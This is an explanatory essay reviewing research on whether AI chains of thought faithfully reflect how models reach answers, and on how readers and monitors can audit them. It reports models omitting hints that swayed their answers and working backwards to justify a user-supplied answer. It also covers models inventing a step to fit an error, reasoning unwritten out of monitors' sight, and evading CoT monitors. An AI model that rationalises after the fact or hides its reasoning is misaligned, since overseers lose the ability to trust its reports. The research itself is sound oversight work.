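A chain counts as faithful if the answer changes for at least one of its sentences. Chains often met this criterion in tests with four small models and four sets of multiple-choice questions. People who rated the steps didn't find the ones that affected the answer especially plausible.

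Tutek and colleagues check that the erasure is precise. For Llama-3-8B, the erased sentence became 21 to 48 percent less probable, depending on the dataset, and the model's score on a general knowledge test hardly changed. The model also kept the same answers to 96 to 98 percent of other questions from the same dataset.

They treat the result as a lower bound on faithfulness, because a model may reach the answer another way or the erasure may have failed. The bound assumes that no answer changed by accident, since an accidental change could make a chain count as faithful by luck. If an erasure changes 2 to 4 percent of unrelated answers, then five erasures, one for each sentence of a typical chain, will change the answer at least once in roughly 8 to 20 percent of cases, if the accidents are independent.

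The method also works poorly on documents. It can erase what a model knows about mosquitoes, but the date of Mara's move is in the file, where the model will read it again. And because the altered model answers without a chain, the test shows only that the model relies on the knowledge the sentence expresses, not that writing the sentence had any effect.

### An unmentioned hint can work through the steps

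The hint experiments have a different weakness, according to Zaman and Srivastava (2025). Their paper *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?*, presented at the ACL conference in 2026, is a reply to the pessimistic reading of those results. They argue that a chain summarizes a computation spread across the whole network, so it has to leave things out, and that omitting a hint doesn't make the rest of the chain false.

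Zaman and Srivastava first reproduced the finding that chains often omit hints that changed the answer. Three small models answered questions from three datasets with a hint from a "Stanford professor", a hint in the metadata, or black squares marking an option. When the hint changed the answer, at least 80 percent of the chains didn't mention it. They then tested those chains in other ways. Replacing the chain with dots changed the answer in more than 20 percent of cases in many settings, and in 60 percent in one. At least half of the chains from the smallest Llama model passed a test using Tutek and colleagues' erasure method. Many chains that fail the hint test therefore do affect the answer, or express knowledge that does.

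Their most useful experiment separates two routes by which a hint can reach the answer. It may act directly, or it may change the chain, which then changes the answer. The researchers mix inputs and chains to measure each route. Here is how that would work for the note from the head of the office, with invented probabilities:

| Input | Chain | Probability of "no" |
|---|---|---|
| File without the note | Written without the note | 0.10 |
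| File with the note | Written without the note | 0.25 |
| File without the note | Written with the note | 0.60 |

The direct effect is 0.25 − 0.10 = 0.15. The indirect effect, through the chain, is 0.60 − 0.10 = 0.50. Most of the note's influence would then pass through the argument about June, although that argument contains no mention of the note.

Among chains that didn't mention the hint, the professor hint had an indirect effect clearly above zero for all three models on all three datasets. This effect was larger than the direct effect in some cases and smaller in others. With the metadata hint, which gives the answer away, the direct effect was generally larger than the indirect effect. The results were less uniform in larger models. For Qwen-3-32B, chains written under the metadata hint made the hinted answer less likely.

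Some of the indirect effect may come from copying. The chains sometimes contain an answer before the researchers ask for one, and a model with "the answer is B" in its own chain will probably choose B regardless of the reasoning.

Zaman and Srivastava also let the models try many times. With 16 attempts, the chance that at least one of Gemma's chains mentioned the professor was close to 90 percent, which they take as a sign that single chains are incomplete rather than unfaithful. But an auditor usually has one chain, and a model that mentioned the professor in only 13 percent of its chains would reach 89 percent over 16 independent attempts (1 − 0.87¹⁶). Random mentions would also produce a steady rise with the number of attempts, because each attempt adds another chance, though Zaman and Srivastava say they wouldn't.

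Their labels for whether a chain mentioned the hint are also weak. The LLM judge that assigned them found only 31 percent of the chains that mentioned the hint, and only 36 percent of the chains it flagged actually did. The researchers therefore repeated two of their tests on chains that contained none of the hint's words, and reached the same conclusions.

The datasets count as multi-hop, but they test general knowledge and don't involve reading a document. One is ARC Easy, where Lanham and colleagues' model got 96 percent right without any reasoning steps.

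Still, an omission doesn't show that the written steps had no effect on the answer, so the central argument holds. Whether an omission makes the chain unfaithful depends on the definition of faithfulness. Barez and colleagues require a faithful chain to disclose every critical factor, so by their definition the chain about June is unfaithful, however much it contributed to the answer. Zaman and Srivastava would call it incomplete.

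How the note influenced the answer matters more to Mara than the choice of word. If it did so through the argument about June, she can send in a statement showing that no fee was due, and the answer may well change. If it did so directly, correcting the written reasons won't help her. In either case, she can't learn about the note from the chain.

### Testing the tests against human labels

Because so many tests disagree, it would help to have chains whose faithfulness is already known. Shen, Wang and colleagues (2025) tried to provide them in *FaithCoT-Bench*. Four models answered questions on logic, common misconceptions, algebra and biology, and two experts labelled more than 1,000 chains as faithful or unfaithful.

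The experts looked for reasoning constructed to justify an answer already chosen, and for chains whose steps don't really connect with each other, the question or the answer. The most frequent sign of these faults was a skipped step, at 24 percent, followed by a one-sided selection of reasons, at 20 percent. The experts first labelled the chains separately, then discussed the cases where they disagreed or were unsure, and discarded any they couldn't settle.

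Shen and colleagues compared eleven ways of detecting the chains labelled unfaithful. LLM judges usually did best. Tests that altered the steps did well mainly in algebra, where each step tends to depend on the one before. Exceptions included Gemini's chains on biology, where deleting steps worked better than either judge.

In July 2026, Angdembay and colleagues reanalysed the released data and split the chains by whether the answer was right. Of the 340 chains labelled unfaithful, 233 (69 percent) had wrong answers. The experts had labelled as unfaithful 45 percent of the chains with wrong answers and 14 percent of those with right answers. Shen and colleagues' paper gives different counts, with wrong answers in only 52 percent of the unfaithful chains, so the share depends on the version of the data.

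The table gives the AUROC of two detectors, where guessing would score 0.5. The step-removal results come from 633 chains by two small models, and the results for the judge, GPT-4o-mini, come from all 1,303 fully labelled chains.

| Detector | All chains | Right answers | Wrong answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Step-removal score | 0.349 | 0.333 | 0.470 |
| LLM judge | 0.782 | 0.830 | 0.679 |

An AUROC of 0.349 is worse than guessing. Given one chain labelled faithful and one labelled unfaithful, the step-removal score ranks the unfaithful one as more faithful about 65 percent of the time.

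Angdembay and colleagues attribute this to the ambiguity described above. A model that really solved the problem can solve it again when a step is missing, so its answer stays the same and its chain gets a low score. Faithful chains with right answers scored 0.230 on average. Chains that justified a right answer after the fact scored 0.405, perhaps because the model could not reach that answer without the text.

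Angdembay and colleagues found the same reversal without human labels. They took problems that a model had got wrong, hinted at the right answer, and kept the chains that reached it without mentioning the hint. When these were compared with chains from problems the model had solved alone, the step-removal score again tended to rank them the wrong way round, with AUROCs of 0.389 and 0.251 for two models. This supports their explanation less than it appears to, as they acknowledge. A model can most easily solve a problem again after a deletion if it has already solved it alone, so the comparison was bound to favour their explanation.

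The judge did much better, but it was least accurate where the answer was wrong, which is where an office most needs help. It didn't receive the correct answers, though it could partly predict which answers were wrong.

### What a reader can label

The experts who labelled FaithCoT-Bench had only the text to judge from. Shen and colleagues acknowledge that nobody can observe the model's internal reasoning and that they use visible signs as a substitute. Angdembay and colleagues add that the experts probably knew which answers were wrong, which may have made them more willing to call the chains of thought with those answers unfaithful.

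If these experts read the chains about Mara, they would have to give the sound chain and the after-the-fact chain the same label. They would probably mark the missing-rule chain as unfaithful because it skips a step, even if it accurately recorded what the model did. They might well judge the chain about June faithful.

Agreement between the experts doesn't help with this, because two readers would also agree about the after-the-fact chain and both be wrong. The experts' kappa was very high, between 0.81 and 0.97, partly because they had discussed the difficult cases and dropped the ones they couldn't resolve. Their agreement shows that two trained readers can apply the same criteria.

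The judge's 0.830 therefore shows that a language model can recognise roughly the same signs as an expert reader, which could help pick out chains that deserve a second look. It isn't evidence that the judge can detect what produced an answer. Nor does the 0.349 prove that the step-removal score fails to measure faithfulness, because the labels aren't reliable enough to settle whether they or the score are wrong when the two disagree. The ambiguity about deleted steps is a better reason to distrust the score, since it doesn't depend on the labels. Measurements inside the network may eventually provide a better standard.

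Experiments on the input don't need such labels, because the researcher already knows what changed. Suppose the regulator runs 100 copies of Mara's file under her own surname and 100 under another. The model refuses 19 of the first group and 4 of the second, and no chain mentions a surname. Chance would rarely produce a difference that large. The experiment establishes that the surname affected the answers and that the written reasons omitted it, as Mara suspected. It doesn't show which steps the model used, or whether the surname affected the answers through those steps.

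## What measurements inside the network show about unwritten steps

Running Mara's file under two surnames can show that the name affected the answer, but not how. To find out, researchers have to examine the numbers the network computes between reading the file and producing a word. These measurements also show how much a model can infer without writing anything. Such unwritten inference limits what an auditor can learn from reading the model's chain of thought.

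### Why long inferences get written down

Nearly all leading language models are transformers. A transformer represents each token as a list of numbers, called a hidden state, and passes it through a fixed series of layers. Each layer updates the hidden state at every position, using what the layer below produced there and at earlier positions. Attention is the part of the layer that brings in information from earlier positions. After the last layer, the model turns the hidden state into probabilities for the next token.

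Information moves up through the layers and forward through the text, but never from a later layer back to an earlier one. A 60-layer model can therefore do at most 60 layers of computation in sequence before it produces the next token. A longer document gives it more hidden states to process in parallel, but no extra layers.

Suppose each hop takes 15 of the model's 60 layers (the 15 is an invented figure). Four hops would fit, but a fifth would need the result of the fourth at the first layer, and the model can get it there only by writing it down. Once "she meets the residence rule" is in the text, the model processes those words from the first layer and has all 60 layers available again.

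*Chain of Thought Monitorability* (Korbak, Balesni et al., 2025) concludes that a transformer must use its chain of thought as working memory on hard enough tasks. It adds that people can usually understand the chain of thought because models learn from human language. The architecture doesn't guarantee this, since a model could in principle give its words meanings that nobody else can decode. Models also write out reasoning that they could have done internally, and further training could change this.

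The argument applies only to long inferences. Refusing Mara because of her surname might take a single step, from the name to a stereotype, so a model would not need to write it down. Korbak and colleagues acknowledge a similar limit for dangerous behaviour that takes little reasoning. They also note that even on a hard task, a chain could contain only the harmless part of the reasoning.

### Finding the middle fact

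A model can complete "The mother of the singer of 'Superstition' is" by identifying the singer as Stevie Wonder and then recalling his mother. A right answer doesn't prove that it took both steps, because it may have learned the full statement in training. Yang, Gribovskaya and colleagues (2024), in *Do Large Language Models Latently Perform Multi-Hop Reasoning?*, therefore looked for internal representations of Stevie Wonder in Llama 2 models.

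Probing, or reading information out of hidden states, usually involves training a small classifier to recognise, say, which singer a hidden state represents. Yang, Gribovskaya and colleagues instead took the hidden state from a middle layer and decoded it as if it had come from the last layer. They checked whether Stevie Wonder's name was more prominent when the prompt described him than when it described someone else.

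This alone wouldn't show that the model used the name. A network may compute associations with a song regardless of the question. Likewise, a probe would probably find "March 2023" in a model that had just read Mara's file, even if the answer came from overlapping words.

The researchers also slightly changed the hidden state to make the name more prominent, and checked whether the answer moved closer to the one for "The mother of Stevie Wonder is". For some types of question, they found evidence of the full two-hop route in more than 80 percent of prompts, but on average the evidence was substantial only for the first hop. Larger models did better on the first hop but not on the second.

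In *Hopping Too Late*, Biran, Gottesman and colleagues (2024) offer an explanation for the weaker second hop. They studied prompts such as "The spouse of the performer of Imagine is" and found that models identified John Lennon in the early layers and the answer only in later ones. If a model identifies Lennon only after the layers that can recall his wife, the second hop starts too late to use them.

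They tested this by patching, which means copying a hidden state from one place or run into another and checking the output. Here they copied a hidden state from a later layer back into an earlier one, so it went through the layers in between again. In up to 66 percent of the cases a model had got wrong, at least one such copy produced the right answer. They tried many combinations of layers, so some of these successes may be luck. Still, the result fits the idea that these models often had the knowledge they needed but too few suitable layers left to use it.

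### Dallas, Texas, Austin

Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) traced a two-hop answer in more detail in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*. They studied how Claude 3.5 Haiku, an Anthropic model, completed a sentence about the capital of the state containing Dallas. They trained a second, more readable network to imitate parts of the original. Its components, called features, tend to respond to recognisable concepts, such as Texas or capital cities. They then drew an attribution graph, a map of how strongly the features active on one prompt influence each other and the output.

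The graph contained the expected route from Dallas to Texas, and from Texas and "capital" to Austin. It also contained a direct connection from Dallas to Austin. Both routes contributed to the output, so the question of whether the model reasoned or took a shortcut may have no simple answer, even for one prompt.

To test the two-hop route, Lindsey and colleagues suppressed the Texas features in the original model and activated California features instead. The model then answered "Sacramento", although the prompt still mentioned Dallas. This is much better evidence than a probe could give, because changing the middle fact changed the answer, as it should if the model uses this route.

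### Three hops, and sometimes more

Newer models are better at multi-step reasoning without writing out the steps. In *Recent LLMs can do 2-hop and 3-hop latent (no-CoT) reasoning on natural facts*, Greenblatt (2026) asked models to immediately answer questions such as which element's atomic number is the age at which Tesla died. GPT-4 got about 10 percent of the two-hop questions and 4 percent of the three-hop questions right, while Gemini 3 Pro got 60 and 34 percent. Every model was at or near chance on four-hop questions.

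Greenblatt obtained Gemini's scores by adding the numbers from 1 to 300 after each question. Without them, Gemini scored only 46 and 18 percent. The numbers contain no intermediate results, so they can't carry a conclusion back to the first layer as a written step would, but they give the network 300 more positions at which to work in parallel. Adding dots didn't help the model that Lanham and colleagues tested in 2023, so only more capable models may be able to use the extra positions.

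If the fourth hop had reduced Gemini's score by the same proportion as the third, Gemini would still have got about 19 percent right. Its near-chance score is therefore some evidence of a limit on depth, and not just of accumulating errors. But four hops isn't a firm limit for models in general. On Omanic, the benchmark with separately scored hops, GPT-5.4 answered 23 percent of four-hop questions exactly without writing out steps. Some of those answers may have been guesses or associations that skipped a hop.

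These questions test facts the model learned in training, whereas Mara's facts are in the prompt. A model only has to find the date of her move in the file and compare it with another date, not recall it. The number of hops it can do without writing them down may therefore be different, and none of these results gives a limit for contracts.

### Perplexity and unwritten reasoning

Developers have started to measure how this ability grows. Perplexity is a score for how well a model predicts text, and lower is better. Developers usually report its logarithm:

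> log-perplexity = average over all tokens of −ln p(the token that actually came next)

If a model gives the three tokens that actually come next probabilities of 0.5, 0.25 and 0.5, its log-perplexity is 0.92 and its perplexity is 2.5, so it is about as uncertain as if it were choosing among two or three equally likely tokens each time. The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Calls For Common AI Safety Limits* gives OpenAI's log-perplexity figures as about 0.99 for GPT-3.5 and 0.91 for GPT-4. A later model, at about 0.76, began to answer long-standing questions in mathematics. Assuming natural logarithms, the three models typically gave the right token a probability of 37, 40 and 47 percent, respectively.

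These are scores for base models, which have been trained only to predict text. OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (Pachocki, 2026), published on 10 November 2026, found that lower base-model perplexity and some architectural changes improve reasoning without a chain of thought. The study covered models from GPT-5 to GPT-6 Astra, according to the business magazine Inc. Russia.

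Lower perplexity plausibly goes with more unwritten reasoning because writers leave out steps that they expect readers to fill in, and a model has to fill in those steps internally to predict the next words well. In a simple example, completing "The capital of the state containing Dallas is" requires the unwritten step that the state is Texas. But these models tend to improve in every respect at once, so a correlation between perplexity and unwritten reasoning is weak evidence that one causes the other. *Hillclimbing perplexity is bad for chain-of-thought monitorability* (draganover, 2026) collects evidence of a strong correlation and asks all leading developers to publish both measurements.

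Perplexity is also hard to compare between developers. The blogger thezvi, in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, points out that it depends on the test text and how a model divides text into tokens, and leaves out everything a model learns after the base stage. By OpenAI's figures, GPT-5.2's base model was little better than GPT-4's, from almost three years earlier. Most of the progress in between came from training after the base stage, including training to reason in writing. Base models started to improve again with GPT-5.3, so tests on models from 2025 may understate how much current ones can do without writing out their steps.

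The OpenAI study also measured controllability, which is how far a model can change its chain of thought. It found that reinforcement learning and training on model-generated data can increase controllability. Pachocki and his co-authors call both measures imperfect proxies for how hard a model is to monitor. A model that can control its chain of thought doesn't necessarily use that control to deceive. In some of the study's tests, according to Inc. Russia, models with more control were no better at evading a monitor.

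Changes in architecture could weaken the fixed-depth argument. A looped transformer sends its hidden states through the same layers several times before it produces a word, so two passes through 60 layers apply 120 layers in sequence. Biran and colleagues did something similar when they copied a late hidden state into an earlier layer. Other designs feed a hidden state back into the network in place of a written word. Korbak and colleagues warned in 2025 that such models might not need to put any of their reasoning into words.

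GPT-6 Astra is "reportedly" a looped transformer, according to draganover, who cites a press report. The Next Web's *Astra appears to think without showing its work* (2026) reports that some safety researchers think the model does less of its reasoning in visible text. Neither account establishes how the model works, but an auditor can no longer assume that a leading model has the depth limit of an ordinary transformer.

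Because a model can carry out steps without writing them down, gaps are harder to interpret for someone who reads only the text. If a chain goes straight from the date Mara moved to "she may apply", the model may have ignored the fee rule, or it may have checked the rule without writing anything. Complete chains are also weaker evidence of how the model reached its answer, because a model that can answer without the written steps may not have used them.

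An office can test this without access to the network by asking the model similar questions and making it answer immediately. If those answers are reliable, the fixed-depth argument gives the office no reason to think that the written steps produced the model's original answers. The model may still have used the steps. If the answers are poor without steps and good with them, writing the steps helped, though not necessarily through the reasoning they describe.

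### Inside a chain as the model writes it

*LLMs Faithfully and Iteratively Compute Answers During CoT* (Kudo, Aoki and colleagues, 2026) examined when the answer appears inside models that do write their steps. On controlled multi-step arithmetic problems, the models worked out the intermediate results and the answer while writing the chain of thought. The answer was not yet in the network when they had finished reading the question.

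Kudo and colleagues conclude that these chains faithfully reflect the computation. For this kind of arithmetic, their result is evidence against the idea that the model settles on an answer first and then writes a justification, but it doesn't show that each written step describes how the model got that step's result. When Lindsey and colleagues traced how Claude 3.5 Haiku added 36 and 59, they found one route that estimated the size of the sum and another that worked out its last digit. When asked how it had done the sum, the model instead described the school method of carrying the 1.

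Lindsey and colleagues also found a model working backwards from an answer. They asked Claude for 5 times the cosine of 23,423, rounded down, and added that a user had got 4. Claude couldn't easily compute the cosine, so it wrote 0.8, which gives exactly 4 when multiplied by 5. The attribution graph traced the 0.8 back to the user's answer. On an easier problem, with the square root of 0.64, the graph matched the written calculation. The graphs showed a difference between the two cases that the written steps did not. This is about as close as any experiment has come to distinguishing Mara's sound chain from the after-the-fact chain.

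Sathyanarayanan, Nagarsekar and Rathore (2026), in *When Chains of Thought Don't Matter*, used patching to measure how much an answer depends on the chain. They ran a model with a chain, replaced the hidden states at the chain's positions with states from a run without one, and recorded how far the log-probability of a reference answer fell. As a control, they did the same at an equal number of random positions outside the chain. Their score, chain-of-thought-mediated influence (CMI), compares the two:

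> CMI = (drop from patching the chain − drop from patching elsewhere) / (sum of the two drops)

Negative values count as 0. If patching the chain lowers the log-probability by 3 and patching elsewhere lowers it by 1, CMI is 2/4, or 0.5. If both lower it by 3, CMI is 0.

| Task | Prompts | CMI of each prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic | 3 | 0.08, 0, 0.13 |
| Logic | 3 | 0.37, 0.56, 0 |
| Question answering | 2 | 0, 0 |

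The paper concludes that models often produce answers through a "bypass circuit" that makes little use of the chain. Eight prompts on a model with half a billion parameters are far too few to support that conclusion. The paper also gives the highest score as 0.375 in one place and 0.564 in another, and it reports an average of 0.166 when the eight scores average 0.142.

Even a CMI of 0 is ambiguous, because it can mean either that patching the chain did nothing or that patching anywhere did equal damage. Sathyanarayanan and colleagues note that two of the four prompts that scored 0, one in logic and one in question answering, reacted strongly to the control patches, which suggests a fragile model rather than an unused chain. The other two, one in arithmetic and one in question answering, are better evidence of a bypass. The scores are also averages over layers, so a low score can hide layers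 where the chain mattered a great deal. Two of the arithmetic prompts had the maximum score of 1 in at least one group of layers.

The two studies may not conflict. Kudo and colleagues' models had to calculate their answers, which weren't available before the chain. When a model can answer a question from memory, the chain contributes little to the answer. This would also explain why Lanham and colleagues' model depended on its steps for algebra but hardly at all for easy science questions.

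Someone could test this explanation on one model and one type of problem by increasing the number of hops, measuring how many the model can complete without writing them down, and patching its written chains at each length. If the difference depends on whether the model needs the chain, the chain should have little influence on short problems and much more on those the model can't solve internally. If the influence stayed low on the long problems too, either the explanation or the patching method would be wrong.

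### Checking a step by its graph

Attribution graphs can also help to check written steps. Zhao, Koishekenov and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying Chain-of-Thought Reasoning via Its Computational Graph*, built a graph for each step written by a version of Llama 3.1 8B. They summarised each graph's structure, such as how many features were active and how strongly they were connected, and trained a classifier to predict from this summary whether the step was correct. The classifier beat methods that used only the model's output probabilities or its hidden states.

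The graphs also gave some clues about what had gone wrong. In one arithmetic problem, the model multiplied before finishing the addition inside the brackets. When the researchers suppressed a feature linked to multiplication, the model did the addition first and got the right result, so the feature had contributed to the error in that case.

The main obstacle to auditing documents is that errors looked different from task to task. Patterns that revealed errors in one of the tasks studied (logical expressions, arithmetic, and mathematical word problems) didn't carry over well to the others. A checker for tenancy disputes would probably need its own labelled steps, and people already struggle to agree on labels for that sort of text.

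The classifier also predicts whether a step is correct, not whether the model used it. Mara's sound chain and the after-the-fact chain could produce different graphs, even though a checker that reads only text could not tell the chains apart. But every step in both chains is correct, so training on correctness would not teach the classifier to separate them. It would need examples of chains whose faithfulness someone had established by other means.

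### When the measurement changes the mechanism

The swap from Texas to California shows what a model does after researchers change its hidden states, but the model may behave differently without that change. Kang, Musker and colleagues (2026) argue in *Schrödinger's CoT* that this is a serious problem for experiments on written steps.

The researchers used gpt-oss-20b, an open reasoning model from OpenAI, to add pairs of three-digit numbers. The model can sometimes do this without writing out steps, so it was unclear whether it would depend on the steps it wrote. The researchers prepared 256 chains in the same format. For 111 + 435, the chain adds 400 to 111, then 30, then 5. They changed a digit in one step and looked at the result the model wrote next. For example, if 511 + 30 becomes 611 + 30, a model that relies on the step should write 641.

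On average, the model followed the change only 39 percent of the time. Even near the end of the chain, where it only had to copy the final sum from the previous sentence, it copied the altered number about half the time and wrote the original sum the other half. This looks like strong evidence that the model often got the answer independently of the chain.

But when the researchers let the model continue writing, it usually corrected the error. They labelled 60 of these continuations by hand. The model explicitly corrected the error in 73 percent and carried it through to a wrong answer in 3 percent. In the remaining 23 percent, it reached the right answer without mentioning the error, either by ignoring it or by adding a made-up step that made the wrong number fit. It is unclear whether the model corrected the error by properly checking the sum or already had the right answer and wrote a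 correction to reach it.

Kang and colleagues suspected that the altered digit itself made the model stop relying on the step, so they tested this by inserting the change at different layers instead of in the text. The model mostly followed the altered number when they inserted it in the middle layers, from 5 to 19, and mostly gave the original result when they inserted it earlier or later. They suggest that the early layers detect the inconsistency and steer later computation away from the altered number, and that a change in the middle layers comes too late for this.

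Changing the number in the late layers reveals little, because the model may already have passed the original on by then. The contrast between the early and middle layers is more informative, because it shows that the same step can look unused or essential depending on where the researcher makes the change. In another experiment, Kang and colleagues forced the model to reuse the attention patterns from undisturbed runs, which stopped it from redirecting its attention after a change. They report that this, too, can shift the model to a different causal route.

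If an auditor changes the date in Mara's chain and the answer stays "yes", the model may therefore have gone back to the file only because of the edit. It might have relied on the written date if that date had not been changed. The evidence comes mainly from one model doing simple addition, although some of the experiments were repeated on DeepSeek-R1. Inconsistencies in a contract may be harder for a model to detect than a wrong digit.

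Attribution graphs avoid part of this problem, since researchers can draw one without changing the prompt or the chain. But the graph describes the more readable substitute network, which only approximates the original. It also takes the attention patterns as given, so it doesn't explain why the model attended to one sentence and not another. An auditor could need that explanation when a file has an exception on another page. Lindsey and colleagues report that their graphs gave satisfying insight for only about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and the examples they published are mostly successes.

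## What readers can judge, and what deployed systems let them see

If Mara appeals against a refusal, she and the judge will have some written text but no attribution graph, and the text may not include what the model wrote before its answer. How much they can learn from it depends on how well people judge written reasoning and on what the system shows them.

### Which earlier step mattered

*Humans Perceive Wrong Narratives from AI Reasoning Texts* (Levy, Elyoseph and Goldberg, 2025) tested whether readers can tell which steps a model relied on. Two reasoning models, DeepSeek-R1 and Qwen3-32B, wrote chains of thought for 15 easy arithmetic problems. Eighty people answered the same 50 multiple-choice questions about those chains. Each question marked a target step and four earlier steps, and readers had to pick the earlier step that, if removed, would have made the model write a different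 target step. They saw the beginning of the new step as a hint.

To find the right answers, the researchers deleted one earlier sentence at a time, kept the rest, and had the model write the target step again. The model always chose the most probable token, so a changed step couldn't be due to random sampling. A language model rated how similar the old and new steps were in meaning, and the researchers used only the clear cases.

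The readers answered 29.0 percent of the questions correctly, and guessing would give 25 percent. The best reader scored 48 percent and the worst 12. Having a science degree, having experience with AI, or taking longer over a question didn't help.

Pooling the votes helped only a little. On 25 of the questions, at least half of the readers chose the same answer, and that answer was right 40 percent of the time according to the results section. The abstract gives 42 percent, but no whole number out of 25 comes to 42 percent, so 40 is presumably correct.

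One example of what went wrong is a question in which James runs three 60-metre sprints three times a week and the target step is "Each sprint is 60 meters." A reader would naturally pick the earlier sentence that restates the problem, including the 60 metres, but the right answer is "Hmm, let me break this down step by step."

Deleting the restatement changes nothing because the model can still read the distance in the problem. Without the filler sentence, the model would write something different next but probably reach the same total. Defining dependence by deletion therefore counts the model as dependent on sentences that affect its wording but, like step-removal scores, not on facts it can find elsewhere.

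Readers did better on at least one question where the deleted sentence contained a new result. In a problem about a dance class, most of them saw that "Let me calculate 25% of 16" depended on the sentence showing that 16 students remained. Scoring such questions separately would be useful. If readers did well on them, the low average would reflect filler and repeated facts more than people's ability to follow an inference.

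The experiment is too narrow to support Levy and colleagues' conclusion that the models use language under very different rules from people. It covers only two models and school arithmetic, and scores differed greatly between the models. Readers scored 37.8 percent on DeepSeek-R1's chains and 20.9 percent on Qwen's, which is worse than guessing. But the result does undermine reviewers' common habit of reading a chain, noticing a sentence that would justify the next one, and assuming that the model used it.

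### Catching wrong answers

A reader may not need to know what the model relied on if the written steps show that the answer is wrong. In *Do Reasoning Representations Help Humans Evaluate LLM Outputs?*, Lim, Shin and Hong (2026) planted single errors in reasoning that GPT-5 had written in six formats, and fifty people looked for them. In a plain chain of thought, they located 95.5 percent of the errors and raised a false alarm on 7.7 percent of the sound chains. In the format they liked best, where the model writes a plan and then carries it out, they located 57.1 percent and raised false alarms on 19.2 percent. So an office that chooses the format its staff prefer might end up with one in which they judge the reasoning less accurately.

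The 95.5 percent is a best case. It comes from only six altered chains, all on arithmetic or logic puzzles, because the researchers didn't plant errors in the plain chains for HotpotQA, the one task with a text to read. The chains in the study also averaged fewer than four steps, and the planted errors were all wrong calculations or false premises, with no omissions.

In *Critical or Compliant?*, Park, Deng and colleagues (2025) did test omissions. They showed each of 800 people one image with a short text, a model's moral verdict on the situation, and the reasoning behind it. Each reader then judged whether the reasoning contained an error.

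| Reasoning | Readers who reported an error (%) |
|---|---|
| Sound | 15.5 |
| Important step left out | 39.4 |
| Contradiction added | 69.0 |
| Invented detail added | 66.3 |

Since 15.5 percent of readers also reported errors in sound reasoning, some of the 39.4 percent were probably right by accident. This is a problem for anyone relying on readers to notice that a chain overlooks the fee rule. Moral verdicts are unusually hard to judge because people disagree about the verdict itself, but an overlooked rule in a contract may be no easier to spot.

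Phrases such as "without doubt" cut the odds of a reader reporting an error by almost 40 percent compared with a neutral tone, but had no clear effect on how much readers trusted the system.

Park and colleagues also found that readers who agreed with a verdict were less likely to report an error, and suggest that agreement makes people examine the reasoning less. But the readers looked for errors before they rated their agreement, so finding an error may instead have made them disagree.

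In both experiments, readers could compare the reasoning with the problem in front of them. In *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations*, Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati (2026) studied what happens when people can't check the answer. They gave high-school graduates hard entrance-exam problems in mathematics, physics and chemistry, each with an answer from DeepSeek-R1. Half of the answers were wrong. There were five groups of 25 people, and each person judged eight answers and earned a bonus for correct judgments.

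| What readers saw with the answer | Right answers accepted (%) | Wrong answers accepted (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 60.4 | 54.2 |
| Full chain of thought | 75.0 | 54.0 |
| Summary of the chain | 66.0 | 51.0 |
| Argument for the answer | 74.0 | 58.0 |
| Arguments for and against | 67.7 | 46.9 |

In the table, readers who saw the full chain of thought accepted more right answers and almost exactly the same share of wrong ones. This doesn't support the abstract's conclusion that chains of thought make people accept more answers whether or not they are right.

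Arguments on both sides helped most with wrong answers, but each group judged only about 100 of them, so a difference of seven points could easily be due to chance. The idea is still easy to try. Aldery's office could ask for the best case against a refusal before it sends the letter.

Readers called the one-sided argument helpful for understanding how the AI had reached its answer in 83.0 percent of cases, although a different model, DeepSeek V3, had written it afterwards. They said the same of the actual chain in only 56.5 percent. Readers accepted 86.7 percent of the answers when they found the chain helpful and 35.6 percent when they didn't, but they judged more answers correctly when they didn't (66.7 percent, compared with 55.8 percent). Being confused by a chain may have helped readers spot wrong answers, although harder problems could also have produced both confusing chains and wrong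 answers.

Links to evidence may help readers more than additional reasoning does. In *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* (2025), when the model's answer was wrong, participants answered correctly 21.8 percent of the time with neither an explanation nor sources, 17.2 percent with only an explanation, 31.8 percent with only sources, and 23.1 percent with both. The explanation therefore seems to have cancelled most of the benefit of the sources. Sources were less effective at helping people accept right answers.

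For Mara, a source would be the sentence in the file that a reason is based on. She couldn't tell from the sources alone that a rule was missing, so the office would also need to list the rules it applied.

Models that review answers have a similar weakness. Tests by developers and the UK government in 2026 found that a written chain of reasoning can make another model's review either more or less accurate. *How Long Reasoning Chains Influence LLMs' Judgment of Answer Factuality* (2026) found that weaker LLM judges approved more answers after reading a reasoning chain.

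### Full chains, summaries and records

All of this assumes that readers can see the chain. Palod and colleagues write that OpenAI, Google and Anthropic seem to show users a summary of the chain rather than the chain itself, citing documents the companies published in 2024 and 2025. Products change quickly, and a company may treat its chat application differently from its service for software developers, so an office has to check the terms for the exact product it uses.

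DeepSeek-R1 provides its whole reasoning chain, which is why Palod and colleagues used it. An office that runs an open-weight model on its own computers can also store everything the model writes. This may be a good reason to choose such a model for decisions that people can appeal, even if a closed model is somewhat more accurate.

A summary can also omit information that the reasoning included. In Young's experiment, models mentioned the planted hints far less often in their answers than in the reasoning before them. Summaries may do better or worse than those answers, but an auditor who sees only the summary can't tell. If the chain mentioned Mara's surname and the summary didn't, the auditor would see only a coherent argument about fees.

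Without the full chain, several kinds of audit are also impossible or much weaker:

| Audit | With only a summary |
|---|---|
| Change the input and compare answers | Still works |
| Check each step against the file | Checks the summary, which may have dropped or repaired a faulty step |
| Delete or alter one of the model's steps | Impossible |
| Find where in the chain the answer settled | Impossible |

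Levy and colleagues left ChatGPT and Claude out of their study for this reason. Even a full chain can omit whatever the model worked out without writing it down. OpenAI's study of November 2026 linked the ability to reason without writing to better base models.

The office can save the file, its instructions to the model, the answer and any summary. But if the developer holds the original chain, the developer decides whether and how long to keep it, unless a contract settles this. An appeal may come a year later, when the model is no longer available. The office could not then repeat the run, and nobody could do the tests it had neglected.

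### How often researchers rely on the chain

Of the 1,000 papers that Barez and colleagues examined, 21.7 percent relied on the chain of thought as an account of the model's computation. The share was higher in medicine (40 percent, or 14 of 35 papers) and autonomous systems (38 percent, or 14 of 37). In one medical use, a model predicts the likelihood of lung cancer from a chest scan and presents its written steps as the reason for the prediction.

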